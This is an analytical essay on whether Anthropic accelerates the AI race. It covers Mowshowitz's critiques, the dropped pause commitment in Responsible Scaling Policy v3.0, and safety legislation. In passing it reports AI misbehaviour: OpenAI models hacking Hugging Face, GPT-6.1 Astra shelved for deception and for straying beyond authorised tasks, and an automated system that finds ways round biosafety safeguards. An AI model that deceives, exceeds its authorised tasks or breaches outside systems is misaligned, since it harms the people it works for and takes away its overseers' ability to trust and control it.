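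In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Mowshowitz said he wanted companies and governments to prepare for a full pause, because otherwise they would either act too late or do it badly in a panic. He didn't think one was warranted yet, and didn't ask Anthropic or anyone else to halt. He also discussed an argument by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Amodei on the 2018 debate research. Irving thought the situation was already so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz disagreed, but was "a lot less confident about this" than two weeks earlier, before more had come out about how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

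That month he also described a thought experiment on *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Suppose that in 2020 someone had offered you a much lower risk of catastrophe if you agreed always to use models three months behind the frontier. He thinks you would accept at once, since you would get the same future three months later. The delay is a great loss only if AI is advancing so explosively that every few months matter enormously, and in that case the danger is enormous too.

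He doesn't think companies should achieve this by delaying releases, because that might not slow research and would leave the public knowing less about the models companies use internally. He would instead limit training runs and the computing power a company can use on unreleased models. The old quarrel over Claude 3 therefore looks slightly misplaced. The policy Gwern remembered, of training the best model and selling the second-best, would have reduced the pressure on OpenAI to release models, but it would also have widened the gap between what companies use internally and what the public knows about, which now worries Mowshowitz.

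### How much research makes up for lost time

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to settle. Neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz makes this calculation, and the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that without Anthropic, dangerous AI would arrive in T months, and that everyone else does an amount r of safety research each month. Anthropic's entry adds a per month but brings the arrival forward by d months. The total without Anthropic is rT. With Anthropic it is (r + a)(T − d). The second total is larger only if

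a / (r + a) > d / T

Anthropic's share of all safety research has to exceed the fraction of the time that it uses up. If T is 60 months and d is 6, Anthropic must supply more than 10% of the research. At exactly 10%, say with r = 9 and a = 1, the total is 540 units with or without Anthropic.

| Months lost (d) | Share needed if T = 60 | Share needed if T = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.5% |
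| 6 | 10% | 25% |
| 12 | 20% | 50% |

Anthropic would say that d is close to zero, because its rivals were going to build these models anyway. Some of its critics also think the effect is fairly small. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* concludes that it does, "at least a little", but argues that the company's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI mattered much more than what Anthropic does now. A defender of the Claude 3 release guessed that leaked methods might speed up the race by three months at worst. Anthropic would also object to holding r fixed, because it believes it pushes rivals to do more safety work.

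Anthropic's share may well be large, since others do so little. In August 2026 Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, whom Mowshowitz quotes, believed only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. If that is typical, Anthropic's share could easily pass 10%.

Mowshowitz would question what counts toward a. Researchers who would have done the same work elsewhere add nothing to the total, and he has described Constitutional AI as too close to capabilities work. He also expects current techniques to stop working on more advanced models, in which case more research on them may not help much. Governments, as well as researchers, need time.

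The calculation also counts every month equally, which contradicts Anthropic's own first premise. If researchers learn most from highly capable models, the last months before dangerous AI are the most valuable. Suppose each of the final 12 months is worth four ordinary ones. The 60 months are then worth 96 ordinary months. Losing six early months removes 6 of those 96, so Anthropic would need to supply just over 6% of all safety research. Losing six of the final months removes 24, which raises the required share to 25%. On these numbers, any acceleration that Anthropic caused in 2023 did fairly little damage to safety research, and the same acceleration shortly before AI becomes dangerous would do four times as much.

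## Whether Anthropic makes rivals safer or competition changes Anthropic

Anthropic could do good by making its rivals more careful, even if it speeds up the AI race a little. But it may also come to act like those rivals, because it needs billions of dollars to stay at the frontier.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei's "race to the top" works only if safety helps a company compete. Engineers who worry about AI can choose where they work, so a company with a good safety record can hire people its rivals wanted. Business customers want models that follow instructions. When one company publishes a safety policy, journalists and employees ask the others why they don't have one. Legislators can also point to the policy, since it is easier to require something a company already does than something the whole industry calls impossible.

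Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy and now works at Anthropic, describes three ways a safety-minded company can have influence. It can find safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, press rivals to behave responsibly, and tell the world what it learns about the risks.

A rival will copy a measure if it gains more in staff, sales and reputation than it loses. Rivals may well copy a test that takes two weeks, but they probably won't copy a year-long pause, because any rival that keeps going gains a year. So even if the race to the top works, it should spread tests, reports and filters much more readily than pauses.

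### What rivals copied

Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. They say many companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz repeats without objection Anthropic's claim that the RSP got OpenAI and DeepMind to write their frameworks.

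Anthropic wasn't the only reason other companies wrote safety policies. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he developed and pitched the idea with METR in 2023, so another company might have adopted it first. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. It seems likely that Anthropic's example led OpenAI to act sooner and shaped what the others wrote, while governments got the slower companies to write policies at all.

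GPT-4 was ahead of Claude 2 in September 2023, but rivals still copied Anthropic's RSP. This is some evidence against premise 5, and it fits Mowshowitz's suggestion that Anthropic could stay modestly behind.

Rivals' copies of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were not very good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers and finds many of their commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%. Some rivals have gone further than Anthropic in places. Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework by September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that it would cover more kinds of risk. OpenAI and Google treat hacking as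 a core risk to test for, whereas Anthropic's RSP no longer lists it.

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

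This is the kind of decision Amodei hoped for, but there is little sign that Anthropic caused it. OpenAI was already under pressure from the Hugging Face breach and the AI workers' petition, and Altman had just backed a slowdown. Customers also don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them. Anthropic may have helped make alignment tests a normal part of a release, but public pressure and OpenAI's own interests are enough to explain why OpenAI acted on the results. The decision delayed OpenAI by only weeks, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

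### The promise to pause

When Mowshowitz called Anthropic's position a "devil's bargain" in 2023, he worried mainly about self-deception. The bargain can go wrong even if a company that raises billions to stay at the frontier still cares about safety. Because there is always a competitor, its leaders can sincerely argue at each step that falling behind would mean losing their research and influence, so one more concession is the safer choice.

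The RSP was supposed to guard against this by settling in advance what Anthropic would do. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that had to be in place before models became capable enough to need them. In the first version, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment ..." whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

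The policy always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

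On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced all this with version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months covering some internal models as well as public ones.

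Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company's behavior depends on its competitors. The first two promises below apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
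| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weaker precautions | No specific promise |

Anthropic's own table stops after the third row. In his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the missing situation is the most likely one, and he presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

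Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the commitment to pause. In April it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing its directors, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report. The July revision clarified when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady because other sources of progress have slowed.

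### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral source. But his arguments are more specific than a general appeal to competition.

He thinks the old policy worked when its goals were hard but achievable. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons because the RSP required it, which took cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities. The next levels would have required defenses against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build those within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

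A threshold with such burdensome consequences gives a company a reason to decide that it hasn't reached it. There is some evidence that this problem was real. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on its RSP updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold that would have triggered new duties, which was being able to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was getting hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Karnofsky can cite this as an example of the bad incentives he wanted to remove, while a critic can say that Anthropic removed a limit just as it was getting close to it.

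Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. He expects that in the current political climate it would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors hire and raise money. He also thinks the leader of a race is better placed to propose a draw than someone who has dropped out. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, and has privately written down what they might be, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

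### What Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitment to pause, and he didn't argue that it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he objected that people had relied on the promise, including when they decided where to work, and that breaking it makes later cooperation between companies and governments harder. He saw the same pattern in the dispute over Claude 3.

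Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Thomas also said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published a version that still called the RSP a public commitment. The discussion may have been tentative, but outsiders deciding how far to trust the policy didn't know about it.

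Much of Anthropic's new policy depends on the company making a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic is usually the one judging whether the argument is strong. He accepted its argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, mostly because the model wasn't capable enough to do it undetected. But he doesn't expect Anthropic to stop finding such arguments convincing at the same point that he does. He also fears that without a commitment to pause, the company won't maintain the practical ability to do so.

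Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt that less had been lost, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. But if companies copy Anthropic's good examples, they can also copy this change, and Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

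Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky puts more weight on the old policy's design flaws. Both explanations can be true, and either way Anthropic dropped a demanding promise before it had to keep it. This is good evidence that competition changed what Anthropic is willing to promise, but weaker evidence that competition changed how Anthropic treats its current models, since the existing safeguards stayed.

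The Risk Report that came with version 3.0 is closer to the self-deception Mowshowitz had in mind. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that it may accelerate other developers, but then listed three reasons why faster AI progress might reduce risk alongside three reasons why it might increase risk. Mowshowitz found the reassuring reasons entirely unconvincing. He thought it was fine to be unsure whether acceleration is good overall, since it brings benefits sooner, but he considered it obviously bad for safety by default. He wrote that this defensiveness made Anthropic much harder to trust.

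### Whether softer goals work

Karnofsky hoped that public goals would push Anthropic as hard as the old commitments had. The first results are mixed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company met one target almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outside people competing for rewards, using eight test questions and three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other.

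The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution and to test its alignment methods thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models. It ran the data check but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it did less of the testing than it had intended. It retired the goal in October 2026. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) still sets dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment while Anthropic considers which would be most useful. Anthropic continues to assess new models for alignment.

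That gap is uncomfortable for a company whose case rests on alignment research. Mowshowitz had already remarked that Amodei and Patel barely discussed alignment in their 2026 interview. He has praised Claude's constitution, and he credits Anthropic with exploring questions about its models that other companies would ignore. But he thinks every plan in the RSP and the roadmap will fail when it matters most unless the constitutional approach basically succeeds on its own.

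### Laws

If no company can be careful alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for one. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint more sharply. He argues that if Anthropic says it must change its plans because nobody wants to slow down, it should have been asking loudly for a slowdown, and he saw very little of that from its leaders over several years.

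Anthropic's record on particular bills has improved. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce those plans before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. The governor vetoed the bill. Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, has criticized Anthropic's stance on it. Anthropic then endorsed California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and supported New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much of which Anthropic was already doing.

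This is probably the race to the top at its most effective, but Karnofsky himself says that regulation has not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. The EU's code of practice goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, though they make the first judgment of that themselves.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) asks for more than SB 53 requires. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would have to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, hire an independent evaluator, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws without being at least as strong. It also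 says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it offers several options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter one.

The framework says little about pace. Anthropic has since given itself until January 15, 2027 to publish options for controlling the speed of AI development or explain why it won't. Amodei's second essay on pacing already goes further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the essay's proposals, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz was still frustrated that Amodei opens his essays by asserting, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

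### When safety costs something

Mowshowitz expects more from a company that takes a stand now than from one that promises to do so later. He gave Anthropic credit for holding to its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance in its dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026. A company that had entirely given in to commercial pressure would probably have conceded. But he doubts Anthropic would be as firm about the risks he considers most important.

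He nevertheless concluded in April that "Anthropic is net helpful", though he respected people who think it is too irresponsible for that. He also offered a better case for the company than its Risk Report had, arguing that a safety-minded developer needs to be at the frontier to get there first, to have the resources for alignment research, and to have bargaining power. But he noted that this is a reason for Anthropic to go fast relative to its rivals, not for everyone to go fast together.

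He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of about six weeks, but reports differ on what it delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a later release for its next frontier model, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general releases. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first major stage of building a model, from November to January. If so, the delay slows Anthropic's progress as well as its sales.

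No rule in the RSP appears to have forced Anthropic to pause the release of its next model, which supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic can hold back without having promised to. The pause came two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so if either company followed the other's example, it was Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the pause also came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies.

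By Mowshowitz's standard, the six-week delay is neither very long nor obviously costly. It is a little over a third of the time METR's time horizon takes to double, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Amodei has said he could extend the delay in January if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. An extension would cost more if OpenAI and Google kept training.
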